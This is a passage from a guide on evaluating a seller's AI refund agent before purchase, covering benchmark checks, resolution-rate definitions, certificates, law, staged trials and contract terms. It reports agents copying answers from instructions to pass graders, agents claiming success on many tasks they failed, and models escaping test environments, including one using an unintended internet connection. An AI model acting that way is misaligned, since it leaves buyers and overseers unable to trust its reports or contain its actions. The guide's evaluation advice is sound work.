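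People also change how they use an agent. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. A failure rate from February would describe developers who wrote much more of the code themselves. The human reviewers' labels can go out of date too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that using the same correction for different models assumes that the reviewer makes errors at the same rates on each. If a new agent writes more persuasive explanations, the reviewer might approve more wrong refunds.

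### What sellers withhold and what they could share

A seller may have good reasons not to show a buyer its traces. A refund trace can contain a customer's name, address and payment details, which the seller may have no right to share. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Privacy limits also restrict the seller's own staff. Anthropic could not manually inspect the data behind its study, so it relied on Claude's classifications, which it checked against internal data where possible.

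Traces may also reveal the instructions and tool designs that set a product apart, and a competitor could use a published failure rate in its advertising. These are understandable reasons for secrecy, but secrecy can also hide poor results. Prosecutors allege that this happened at the shopping app nate, whose founder called the automation figures a trade secret.

Many useful figures don't identify anyone. *Recall Isn't Enough* (2026) publishes totals from a deployed system but leaves out conversation histories, payment records and exact times linked to users. Users started 524 sessions, of which 398 finished and 323 were suitable for analysing the results. If a seller reported 300 successes among those 323 sessions, the success rate would be 93%, but only 57% as a share of all sessions started. The remaining sessions may not all have been failures, but a buyer needs to know about them.

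Baumann and colleagues made a similar calculation for sessions missing from their dataset. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If users had abandoned 20% of all sessions without leaving a record, and each of those scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

A seller of refund agents could publish a monthly summary like this invented one:

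| Figure | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests received | 50,000 |
| Completed by the agent | 44,000 |
| Handed to staff | 5,000 |
| Abandoned or stopped by a limit | 1,000 |
| Completed runs that staff checked at random | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions among those checked | 30 |
| Second payments blocked by the database | 40 |
| Second payments that went through | 2 |

A buyer could work out that the agent completed 88% of requests and made a wrong decision in about 3% of those, give or take one percentage point. From the 40 blocked payments, the buyer could see how much the agent depended on the database rule, which the buyer's own system might not have. The summary should also give the dates of product changes, the cost of the most expensive runs and the date of the final payment check. A buyer who needs the traces themselves has to get access to them written into the contract.

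Totals can still hide a rare problem. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups of actions that came from too few customers or tool calls. If a company selling a refund agent did the same, and only one of its retailers accepted payment with two cards, failures on those orders could be missing from the published breakdown.

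## What do a seller's scores, documents and certificates establish?

A seller is more likely to offer the retailer a benchmark score, a customer success rate, a safety document and a certificate or two than monthly totals. Each describes a particular version over a particular period. The retailer also needs to know who checked each one, because sometimes only the seller did. A genuine certificate may cover the seller's security procedures rather than how its agent handles refunds.

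### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score shows how many points one version of a model, in one scaffold, earned on a fixed set of tasks. The seller has often run the test itself. Independent results, such as Princeton's reliability tracker, cover general models, not a company's finished refund product.

Even an honest score shows only that the grader awarded credit. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined whether agents had earned that credit and could earn it again. They used 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, where a program compares the agent's output with an expert's. Five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, attempted each task once. The researchers then applied four checks:

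1. **Regrading.** They ran the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output, to see whether it confirmed the score.
2. **Tracing the answer.** They looked for the source of each value in the answer. A value passes if it comes from code the agent ran or a file it read. It fails if the agent typed it in without any calculation, or copied it from the instructions when the task was to work it out.
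3. **Checking the report.** They compared the agent's closing message with the regraded result.
4. **Repeating the task.** They ran the agent five more times to see whether all five results fell in the same band (pass, partial credit or fail).

For the refund agent, the second check would catch a run that paid the right $40 without looking up the order.

The researchers repeated 50 of the 108 tasks with all five agents. The share of tasks whose results changed band ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 84 passes the agents had recorded on these tasks, only 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score that regrading confirmed, but it had copied the answer from the instructions. Its five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

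Sediqin and colleagues also applied the checks to Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They took runs of five agents, some with newer models, from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Passes remaining | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the benchmark | 84 | 180 |
| After regrading | 50 | 156 |
| After also requiring five runs in the same band | 34 | 90 |
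| After all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The counting rules are strict, so the 22.6% does not mean that the other passes were false. Ten of the 84 failed the first check only because their graders could not run outside the original test system. Excluding these ten raises the share to 25.7%. Nine passes failed the second check because the researchers had nothing to trace, not because they found anything wrong.

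A passing result also fails the fourth check if even one repeat falls in a different band. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each run of a task would fail this check about 41% of the time. That may be a fair standard for an agent that sends money, but it is harsh for a research assistant whose work someone will read.

The rules are lenient in one respect. The five repeats must agree with each other but don't have to match the original result, so the 19 trusted passes include one by Gemini, which then scored zero on all five repeats.

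The results on stability are also noisy. In an earlier round of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25.3%. The researchers drew the 50 tasks from those 87. At the same rate, about 13 of the 50 should have been unstable, but 23 were in the second round.

The second and third checks rely partly on votes by a language model. The other two checks account for 50 of the 65 rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam, so the main finding does not depend heavily on those votes. The researchers also read all 63 runs in which the second check had flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and agreed with every verdict.

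All four authors work for Centific, an AI data company that may benefit if buyers distrust bare scores. They plan to release their code once a journal or conference accepts the paper, and until then outsiders cannot easily repeat the study. The conclusion that many passes would not hold up if checked again seems sound, since the 60,000 coding runs described earlier also showed many unstable results. But a buyer can't just lower another seller's score by 22.6%, because that share was nearly twice as high on the second benchmark.

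A score for one version is also weak evidence about the next. On Terminal-Bench, 57% of Claude Opus 5.5's passes cleared all four checks, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 5. On Agents' Last Exam, the older model did better, with 8 of 20 compared with 4 of 20 for the newer one. These samples are too small to show which model is more dependable. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that a model update can change an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy does not show, and recommends retesting at regular intervals.

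A buyer should be especially careful with a success rate based on the agent's own reports. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 reported success on 25% of the tasks it had failed, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 31%. Their predecessors did so on 47% and 63%, respectively. If the refund agent mishandled 2,000 requests a month and reported a quarter of them as successes, the seller's figures would omit 500 failures a month.

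To repeat the first three checks, a buyer needs the trace of each run, the agent's output, and a working copy of the grader, including the correct answers. For the refund agent, the output would be the final state of the test database. The fourth check requires either several saved runs of each task or access to the agent. If the seller tested the agent on invented customers, privacy is a weak reason for refusing to share these files. A seller that plans to reuse a test may not want to release the answers, but it could let the buyer run the grader at the seller's office.

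### Customer results

Sellers of customer-service agents often advertise a *resolution rate*, the share of conversations that the agent settled without human help. This figure comes from real customers, which is a clear advantage over a benchmark, but it depends on which conversations the seller includes and what counts as settled.

In Fin's *Resolution Rate*, Intercom advertises an average resolution rate of 76% across all customers of its agent, Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company counts a conversation as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an "assumed resolution". This includes conversations where a frustrated customer gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

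Suppose the retailer's 50,000 conversations in one month end like this:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Staff took over before the agent could answer | 10,000 |
| The customer confirmed that the answer helped | 12,000 |
| The customer left with the problem solved | 10,000 |
| The customer gave up and left | 6,000 |
| The customer asked for more help | 12,000 |

The retailer could calculate at least four success rates from these numbers:

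| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the customer | All 50,000 | 24% |
| Problem solved | All 50,000 | 44% |
| Confirmed or assumed | All 50,000 | 56% |
| Confirmed or assumed | The 40,000 the agent answered | 70% |

The last row follows Intercom's definition, and its figure is 26 percentage points higher than the share of customers whose problem the agent solved. At Intercom's listed price of $0.99 per resolution, the retailer would also pay $5,940 for the 6,000 customers who gave up.

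Some of the definition's rules protect the buyer. Intercom removes the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It also doesn't charge when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. But Fin can be set to collect information before it passes a customer to staff. If a customer asks for a person and then doesn't reply when Fin asks for this information, Intercom still counts and charges for a resolution.

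In July 2026 Intercom began calculating the resolution rate as a share of the conversations the agent had a chance to answer, instead of all those in which it was active. In Fin's example, a company has 1,000 conversations, and the agent resolves 250. The agent was active in 750 but had a chance to answer only 500, because the company's own rules sent the other 250 to staff. The resolution rate used to be 250 out of 750, or 33%, and is now 250 out of 500, or 50%.

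The new figure is a reasonable measure of how well the agent answers, since it excludes conversations the agent had no chance to handle. But a buyer comparing June with August could mistake the change in formula for an improvement in the agent. To judge how much work would remain for staff, a buyer needs Intercom's "automation rate", which is 25% under both formulas. Anyone shown the 76% should ask for the automation rate for the same customers.

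Other sellers count differently. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* explains that the company's standard messaging agents must wait for 72 hours without activity. A language model then judges the conversation, unless the customer has said that the problem is solved. This should exclude some customers who gave up, but the model reads only the conversation, so it could count a case as resolved even if a promised refund never arrived. Zendesk also treats visits through different channels as separate, so a customer who asks about the same lamp in two places might produce two resolutions. A 70% rate from one company and a 60% rate from the other would not show which agent is better.

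Neither definition requires anyone to check that the agent made the correct payment, so a duplicate refund would probably count as a success.

The seller counts the resolutions, but existing customers can check some of them. Intercom lets its customers open every conversation it has charged them for. A prospective buyer could ask one of these customers to read a random sample of 200 assumed resolutions and report how many problems the agent had actually solved.

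The buyer should also get the definition in writing. At an event in May 2025, Intercom told customers that it would not charge for a conversation if an employee replied after Fin. After a customer questioned the billing on the company's forum (bosbeest, 2025, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*), Intercom acknowledged that its statement had been wrong.

### Safety documents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. Thirteen of these products were business platforms, the kind a retailer might use to build a refund agent. The index's website still carried this edition in June 2026.

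The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing in 135 of 240 cases. The gaps were largest for the business platforms, where they found nothing in 69 of 104 cases. Nine developers published scores for what their agents could do, but often without matching safety information.

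Many sellers can offer a *system card*, a developer's report on a system's tests and risks, but it usually describes the underlying model rather than the agent. Staufer and colleagues found cards for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. If a refund agent runs on Claude, the seller might show the retailer Anthropic's card for that model. Anthropic's tests, however thorough, would not have included the seller's scaffold or payment tool. Changing only the scaffold nearly halved one model's score in the coding tests described earlier.

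A document may also confirm that a test took place without giving its result. HubSpot, which sells business software, had an outside company try to break into its Breeze agents, but the index found no published method or results. A buyer therefore can't tell how thorough the test was or what it found.

An empty entry in the index does not prove that a company did no testing. The researchers used public information and gave companies four weeks to correct it, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A seller may also show test results to a serious buyer in confidence. The index left out agents built for a single purpose, so a product that only handles refunds might be documented better or worse than the agents listed.

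Sellers of business platforms have a better reason than secrecy for publishing little. Their customers choose the instructions, connect the tools and set the permissions, so a test of the default settings would reveal little about an agent that the retailer had connected to its own payment service. The seller should still run that test, although there is good reason to treat it as incomplete.

### Certificates

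Certificates are more common than published safety results. In the index, 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2. These two cover how an organisation works, while a newer scheme, AIUC-1, also includes tests of the agent's behaviour.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system". This system is the set of policies, objectives and processes the organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. The organisation has to assess risks, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct problems. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate for agents.

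A company can apply the standard to AI it uses as well as AI it sells, and it has to define the system's scope. The retailer should read the scope on the certificate, because it might cover the tool that sorts the seller's job applications but not the refund agent. Certificates of this kind normally last three years, with a check each year. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a companion standard for the bodies that issue these certificates, meant to make their audits competent and consistent.

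SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession and produces an accountant's report rather than a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and *processing integrity* are optional. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. It is the part closest to the refund agent's job, so the retailer should check whether the seller's report includes it.

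A good security audit is still useful, because a refund agent handles addresses and payment details, but it does not establish that the agent behaves reliably. The Princeton researchers argue that two widely used NIST security frameworks deal with attackers but do not fully cover agents that behave unreliably without being attacked. They contrast this with aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be.

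AIUC-1 comes closer to testing an agent's behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It requires outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. They look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope.

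According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps a company fix its shortcomings and runs the technical tests before an audit. One of the auditors, BSI, reviews the company's governance, policies and operational controls. Intercom says in Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | How an organisation manages AI | Controls over security, and sometimes other areas | An agent's behaviour and the controls around it |
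| Who checks | A certification body | An accounting firm | Technical testers and an auditor |
| Period | Usually three years, with yearly checks | One date or a stated period | 12 months, with tests at least every three |
| What a buyer still doesn't know | How often the agent fails | How often the agent fails | How often it fails on the buyer's own requests |

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) quotes the criticism that the same company both certifies agents and insures them. An insurer loses money when an agent it has approved causes damage, so it has a reason to test carefully. But it also gains customers by approving agents, and it may have helped those customers prepare for the test. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has its own interest in how buyers see the scheme.

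Even a strict AIUC-1 test might miss duplicate refunds, the retailer's main worry. The agent is allowed to send refunds, so a second payment after a lost reply may not look like an unauthorised action. The buyer should ask for the test report and check whether the tests included lost replies, how many runs there were and how many failed. Even if the testers made 1,000 refunds without a duplicate, the usual 95% upper bound would still allow about 150 duplicates a month.

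The agent can also change between tests. The problems that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 lasted less than seven weeks in all, so they could have fallen entirely between two quarterly tests.

### Legal duties

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual advertising claims before making them. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general writing in independent tests, little better than a coin toss, and that Workado had trained it for academic writing but presented it as suitable for a wide range of texts. Under the settlement, Workado may advertise the accuracy of such tools only if it has competent and reliable evidence.

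Workado's product was not an agent, but the same rule applies to a seller who advertises that a refund agent is 98% accurate. A seller who follows the law must already have evidence for that number, so a retailer can fairly ask for it, although the rule doesn't give buyers a right to see it. The FTC does not approve such claims in advance, so a published number has not necessarily been checked by anyone. Vague praise such as "industry-leading" is harder to challenge than a number.

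The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires them to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The Act does not set a general minimum score, and for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance.

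These duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. For AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, they have been postponed until 2 August 2028.

Whether these rules cover an agent depends on what it is used for. An agent that only refunds broken lamps would normally fall outside them. If the retailer also used it to decide which customers could pay in instalments, it would probably be assessing their creditworthiness and so be covered. A retailer that buys an ordinary refund agent therefore can't rely on the Act for an accuracy figure, even after 2027.

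The buyer can also be responsible for what an agent tells customers. The Princeton researchers cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about a discounted fare. The small-claims decision does not bind courts elsewhere. But if the refund agent promises $80 for a $40 lamp, the retailer may itself have to deal with the customer's claim, whatever certificates the seller holds.

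## What can a buyer test before signing, and what belongs in the contract?

A retailer that can't get a failure rate from a seller's documents can measure one in a trial. Giving the agent more access to the retailer's systems makes the trial more informative but also lets the agent do more harm. It therefore makes sense to extend access in four stages, moving to the next only when the results justify it.

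| Stage | What it can verify | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases in a copy of the retailer's systems | Decisions on real requests | Building the copy, checking results | Nobody answers the agent's questions |
| Live-like tests in the copy | Conversations, tool faults, repetition | Preparing customers and faults | Simulated customers may behave unlike real ones |
| Shadow mode | Decisions on today's requests, speed | Paying staff and agent for the same work | Customers' reactions, anything after a payment |
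| Small live pilot | Real payments and reactions | Losses up to a set limit | Rare failures, requests outside the limits |

A seller may refuse to run a live pilot without a contract. The retailer can then sign a contract for the pilot alone, with the right to leave if the results fall below an agreed level.

### Past cases in a copy of the system

The retailer copies its order database, refund policy and payment service, and gives the agent requests from recent months. Each case has to start with the database as it was when the request arrived. If the copy already contains the refund that an employee later paid, the agent will rightly refuse to pay again, and the grader will count this as an error.

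The copy must have no connection to live systems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several AI companies whose models got out of test environments in the summer of 2026. One of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. If someone left a live payment password in the retailer's copy, the refund agent could send real money during a test.

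Recorded decisions are a useful comparison, but they can be wrong. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a small model that decides which caregivers a home-care service should contact. In 77 of 880 past cases, it disagreed with the recorded decision, which a larger model had made. A professional scheduler, who did not know which model had made which decision, preferred the small model's decision in 48 of those cases and the recorded one in 29. A company that treated its records as correct would have counted all 77 disagreements as errors by the small model.

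The scheduler also judged 115 cases in which the models agreed, because both can be wrong. The small model had a lower rate of wrongful rejections than the larger one (2.4% compared with 9.8%) but a higher rate of wrongful approvals (27.3% compared with 19.9%). A refund agent that changed in this way would please customers but cost the retailer money, so the retailer should count wrong refusals and wrong payments separately.

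The wording of an instruction can also matter. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public services, found that agents left to decide for themselves read the records but did not act, while agents given a direct instruction acted without reading them. The retailer should include cases in which an employee directly tells the agent to refund an order, and see whether it still checks the payment history. The study also found that agents rarely tested the limits of their access when a scenario had realistic content. That finding may not hold when agents have little information, so some cases should have almost empty records.

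*Read and Ignore* used four invented scenarios because a test built from live records is as sensitive as the records. The retailer can reduce this problem by replacing names and addresses and keeping the test cases on its own computers.

### Conversations in the copy

In the second stage, someone has to play the customer and answer the agent's questions, which a language model can do cheaply. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared people using a shopping assistant with language models simulating those same people. The models took about as many turns as the people did and usually made the same decision about whether to buy (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect).

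*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested how well agents obtain facts from an expert, and found that a model playing the expert from only notes and rules did not answer as people do. The researchers therefore recorded people in the expert's role and used the recordings to build a more realistic simulation. They paid particular attention to how people reject a plan, because a rejection that includes the missing fact lets the agent correct the plan without having asked for that fact.

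The same thing can happen with refunds. A customer who replies "No, I paid with two cards" supplies a fact the agent should have asked for. If simulated customers do this more often than real ones, the agent will look better than it is. To check, the buyer could have employees play the customer in 30 of the conversations and compare the results.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software blocks the agent's actions on real requests, and staff do the work as usual. In a week, the retailer can see the agent's decisions on about 11,500 current requests without risking any refunds. The agent still reads customers' data, so the retailer has to settle privacy terms with the seller first.

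Customers never see the agent's messages in shadow mode, so the test cannot show how they would react. Each run also becomes less realistic once the agent tries to act. If it asks for a photograph of the lamp, none arrives. If it issues a refund, the software has to return either an error, which may prompt the agent to try again, or an invented receipt, which won't match the order history. The agent's first decision is therefore the most reliable part of the record.

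If the agent attempts no second payment in 11,500 shadow runs, the usual upper bound is about 13 duplicate payments a month. This bound excludes duplicates caused by lost replies, because shadow runs send no payment requests to the payment service and so there are no replies to lose.

Between shadow mode and a live pilot, the agent can draft each refund and reply for an employee to approve. Pan and colleagues found this arrangement in production, for example where engineers carry out an agent's recommendations for keeping computer systems running. This stage shows how customers respond, but employees may start approving drafts without reading them. According to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, a forum of four UK regulators wants human involvement in significant decisions to be more than rubber-stamping. The retailer can measure how often employees miss errors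 by planting wrong drafts. If employees approve 10 out of 50, about a fifth of the agent's real errors may get through too.

### A small live pilot

In the pilot, the agent might handle 1,000 real requests in a month, with no refund over $50 and no more than $2,000 in refunds a day. The payment system, not the agent's instructions, should enforce both limits. Then even if every payment on one day were wrong, the retailer would lose at most $2,000 in refunds.

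In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) recommends a spending cap, a fresh confirmation before important actions, a receipt and a way to undo the action. The advice is for businesses whose customers use agents to deal with them, but the same safeguards suit a business's own agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to control which systems an agent can reach and to make sure they can stop it immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

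The retailer should choose the 1,000 requests at random from those under $50. If staff send the agent only easy requests, the pilot will have the same selection problem as a demonstration. Even with random selection, a pilot of this size with no duplicate payments cannot rule out 150 a month at full volume. The pilot also does not test larger refunds, or customers who learn later how to trick the agent.

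Customers in a pilot have the same rights as any others. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treats a business as responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplies the agent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law* notes that the CMA's examples include refund handling and that fines can reach 10% of annual global turnover.

### A worked trial of the refund agent

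Before the live pilot, the retailer runs a trial in the copy of its systems:

1. It lists the severe failures: a second payment, a refund to a stranger's card, and the release of another customer's address.
2. It draws 300 different past requests at random and runs each once, to set a bound on severe failures.
3. It picks 30 more requests, mostly of kinds that have caused errors before, and runs each ten times to measure consistency.
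4. It accepts the agent for the next stage only if no severe failure occurs.

Checking all 600 results would take 30 hours of staff time at three minutes a run. The model's input would cost less than $100 at the prices used earlier. Building the copy would account for most of the expense.

The rule in step 4 can pass an agent that should fail or reject one that should pass. The third column below covers only the 300 single runs. The last column adds the 300 repeated runs and treats them as if they were new cases. Repeated runs are usually less informative than new cases, so the real figure for the whole trial lies between the two columns.

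| True rate of severe failures | Failures a month | Chance of passing the single runs | Chance of passing all 600, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 41% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 74% | 55% |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 99.7% | 99.4% |

An agent that fails in 0.3% of runs has a 41% chance of passing the single runs, and the retailer would then face about 150 severe failures a month. Even an agent that fails in only 0.1% of runs has a 26% chance of being rejected on the single runs alone. Passing the trial justifies starting a limited pilot but doesn't justify giving the agent all 50,000 requests.

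Repeated attempts weaken the rule. A seller whose agent fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the single runs in one attempt, but a 14% chance of passing at least once if it may try three times with new cases. If five sellers with equally bad agents each try once, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. The retailer should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance and, if many sellers took part, test the winner again on new cases.

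Suppose the agent has no severe failure and handles 279 of the 300 single requests correctly. Its ordinary success rate is 93%, give or take three percentage points. In the repeated part, it gets 22 of the 30 requests right all ten times and 2 wrong all ten times. Its results on the other 6 vary, and it succeeds in 42 of those 60 runs. Its pass@1 on these harder requests is 87%, and its pass^10 is 73%.

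If all 30 requests had the same 87% chance of success, only about 8 would have gone right ten times in a row, but 22 did. The errors are therefore concentrated in certain requests, and the retailer can read the 8 that failed at least once to see what they have in common. But a request that went right ten times isn't necessarily safe, because ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

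### Choosing the threshold

No trial can show that a severe failure never happens, so the retailer still has to decide how low a rate to demand. It can start from the cost of one failure. Suppose the agent saves $2 per request, and a duplicate payment costs $50, of which $40 is the refund and $10 is staff time. The savings would disappear if duplicates reached

$2 / $50 = 4% of requests.

If the retailer will accept losing at most a quarter of its $100,000 monthly savings, the duplicate rate can be no higher than 1%, which would cost $25,000 a month. A test of 300 clean runs can support a limit of about 1%.

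Releasing a customer's address might cost the retailer $20,000 in legal work, compensation and lost trade. The same calculation gives a limit of one in 40,000 requests, which would take about 120,000 runs without a failure to support. A trial can't reasonably include that many, so the retailer has to prevent the failure by other means, such as giving the agent access only to the records of the customer it is serving.

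Rejecting a good agent also costs the retailer money. If a second trial delays the purchase by two weeks, it loses about $50,000 in savings. The 473-run test described earlier, which allows one failure, takes only about nine more hours of checking than the test that allows none, and it rejects an agent that fails in 0.1% of runs 8% of the time instead of 26%. But a retailer that uses it has to be willing to accept an agent it has seen fail.

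### Four probes for repetition

The 300 ordinary requests may contain no lost replies or crashes, so the retailer should cause them deliberately in the copy. It should write down what counts as passing each of these tests before running it.

| Probe | The agent passes if |
|---|---|
| Let a refund go through, but return a timeout instead of the receipt | The payment record shows exactly one refund, and the customer does not hear that it failed |
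| Make the order system return "processing" every time | The agent stops after five identical checks and passes the case to staff, without paying |
| Stop the run just after the payment and start it again | There is still one refund, and the customer receives one reply |
| Set a spending limit at half the cost of a normal run | Paid calls stop at the limit, a restart does not reset it, and staff receive the unfinished case |

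The number five in the second probe is a matter of choice. It should apply only to checks made within a short period, since some repeated checks are useful.

In the fourth probe, the retailer should check the bills from all its providers as well as the agent's own count of spending, because that count may miss a tool's automatic retries.

Thirty runs of each probe are enough to find most missing safeguards. If the agent pays again after 20% of forced timeouts, ten runs would miss the fault 11% of the time, while thirty would miss it about 0.12% of the time. After any failure, the retailer should repeat all four probes on the corrected version, because a new safeguard against duplicates might also block valid refunds.

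### When the buyer is small

A shop with 200 refund requests a month has little use for a trial of 600 runs. It can instead run the agent on 30 past requests in a test account, with invented names, and repeat three of the hardest ones ten times each. It can also interrupt a run by closing the program, and ask the seller to hide a payment confirmation from the agent while the owner watches.

An agent that completes 30 test runs without failing could still fail 9.5% of the time, or 19 times a month, so the shop should not let it pay anyone yet. The agent can draft the refunds for the owner to approve. At 30 seconds per refund, approval takes 100 minutes a month and removes most of the need for a long trial. The shop can also ask its payment provider for a daily refund limit and sign a contract that it can end each month.

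Larger buyers have difficulties too. In March 2026, the British trade association techUK held a workshop with sellers, buyers and lawyers. According to its *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline*, buyers lack the bargaining power or the technical knowledge to demand better information from sellers. Participants also reported that sellers switch on AI inside products under existing contracts, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. A shop's customer-service software might therefore already include a refund agent, so the shop should ask before paying for another.

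Small buyers could share the testing. If ten shops use the same product with the same payment system and each tests 30 of its own requests, together they have 300 different cases. A buyer could instead hire an outside tester. CREST, a non-profit, has launched a standard and accreditation for companies that test the security of AI systems, though an accredited security test might not cover duplicate refunds.

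### Sellers' limits on testing

Before a trial, the buyer should read the seller's terms for rules on automated use, attempts to make the product misbehave, and publication of results. Sending 600 requests in an hour might break a usage limit. Using a simulated customer to try to trick the agent into paying might count as an attack on the seller's service. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing performance results without permission, and a general confidentiality clause can have the same effect.

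Sellers have some good reasons for these rules, since large tests use computing power and a badly designed test can produce a damaging but false result. But a ban on sharing would prevent the ten shops from pooling their cases, and might stop a buyer from showing its results to an insurer. The buyer should ask for written permission that states the dates, the number of runs, the kinds of test and who may see the results. If a seller refuses any test on the buyer's own cases, the buyer has only the evidence the seller chose to provide.

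The terms may also let the seller keep the test cases. Local Government Lawyer warns that many suppliers' standard AI contracts include broad rights to reuse the buyer's data. A seller that kept the 300 requests could adjust its agent to them, and a second trial on the same requests would then be weak evidence of how the agent handles new ones. The retailer should hold back a fresh set of requests for each repeat trial.

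### What belongs in the contract

A contract should first state what the agent is for. *Procuring Trust* (Markham, 2026) points out that "AI-powered" is not a contract requirement, so a buyer has to specify the exact use and the part AI plays in it. For the retailer, this means naming the kinds of refund the agent may pay, the largest amount, and the cases it has to pass to staff. The contract should also name the versions of the model, instructions and tools that passed the trial.

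Some large companies avoid the problem by banning their suppliers from using any agents. Mondaq's article on the UK regulators calls this too blunt, because it also rules out agents that never touch the buyer's data, such as one that schedules the supplier's own staff. The retailer wants to buy an agent, so limits on what the agent may do are more useful to it than a ban.

A new US contract clause shows what a powerful buyer can demand. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued the clause for language-model systems on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that it applies where the language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data directly. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued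 an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* give its deadlines and limits. The table compares these with terms that would suit the retailer.

| Subject | The GSA clause | What the retailer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 30 days' notice before a material change, such as a new model | Notice of new instructions and tools, and a repeat trial |
| Worse performance | Notice within seven days of a change that degrades performance or safeguards | The right to return to the previous version |
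| Logs | A summary of the agent's recorded steps, including through a programming interface | Every tool call, with its time, result and version |
| Stopping | The government may suspend use at any time | No minimum fee while the agent is off |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours | The same notice for wrong payments |
| Exit | Export in standard formats, then deletion of the data | A list of refunds still in progress |

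The terms on changes matter most, because a new version can make the trial results outdated. One short instruction affected Claude Code's quality, and a seller might not consider such an edit a "material change". The retailer could require the seller to run 100 fixed requests and the four probes after any change, and another 300 past requests after a change of model. The old version should stay in use until the new one passes.

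A company that sells refund agents usually depends on another company's model, and may not learn of a change in time to give notice. The GSA clause makes contractors responsible even when they do not control the model. If the provider withdraws the model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of finding out. A retailer can ask for the same arrangement, so that the seller has to get the notices it needs from its supplier.

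The clause reasonably requires a summary of the recorded steps, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. But a summary might leave out a failed payment request that the agent later repeated. The retailer's contract should also address ownership, because the definition of the government's data outputs excludes metadata and logs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The contract should state that the retailer may keep and copy the traces of its own customers' requests, and for how long.

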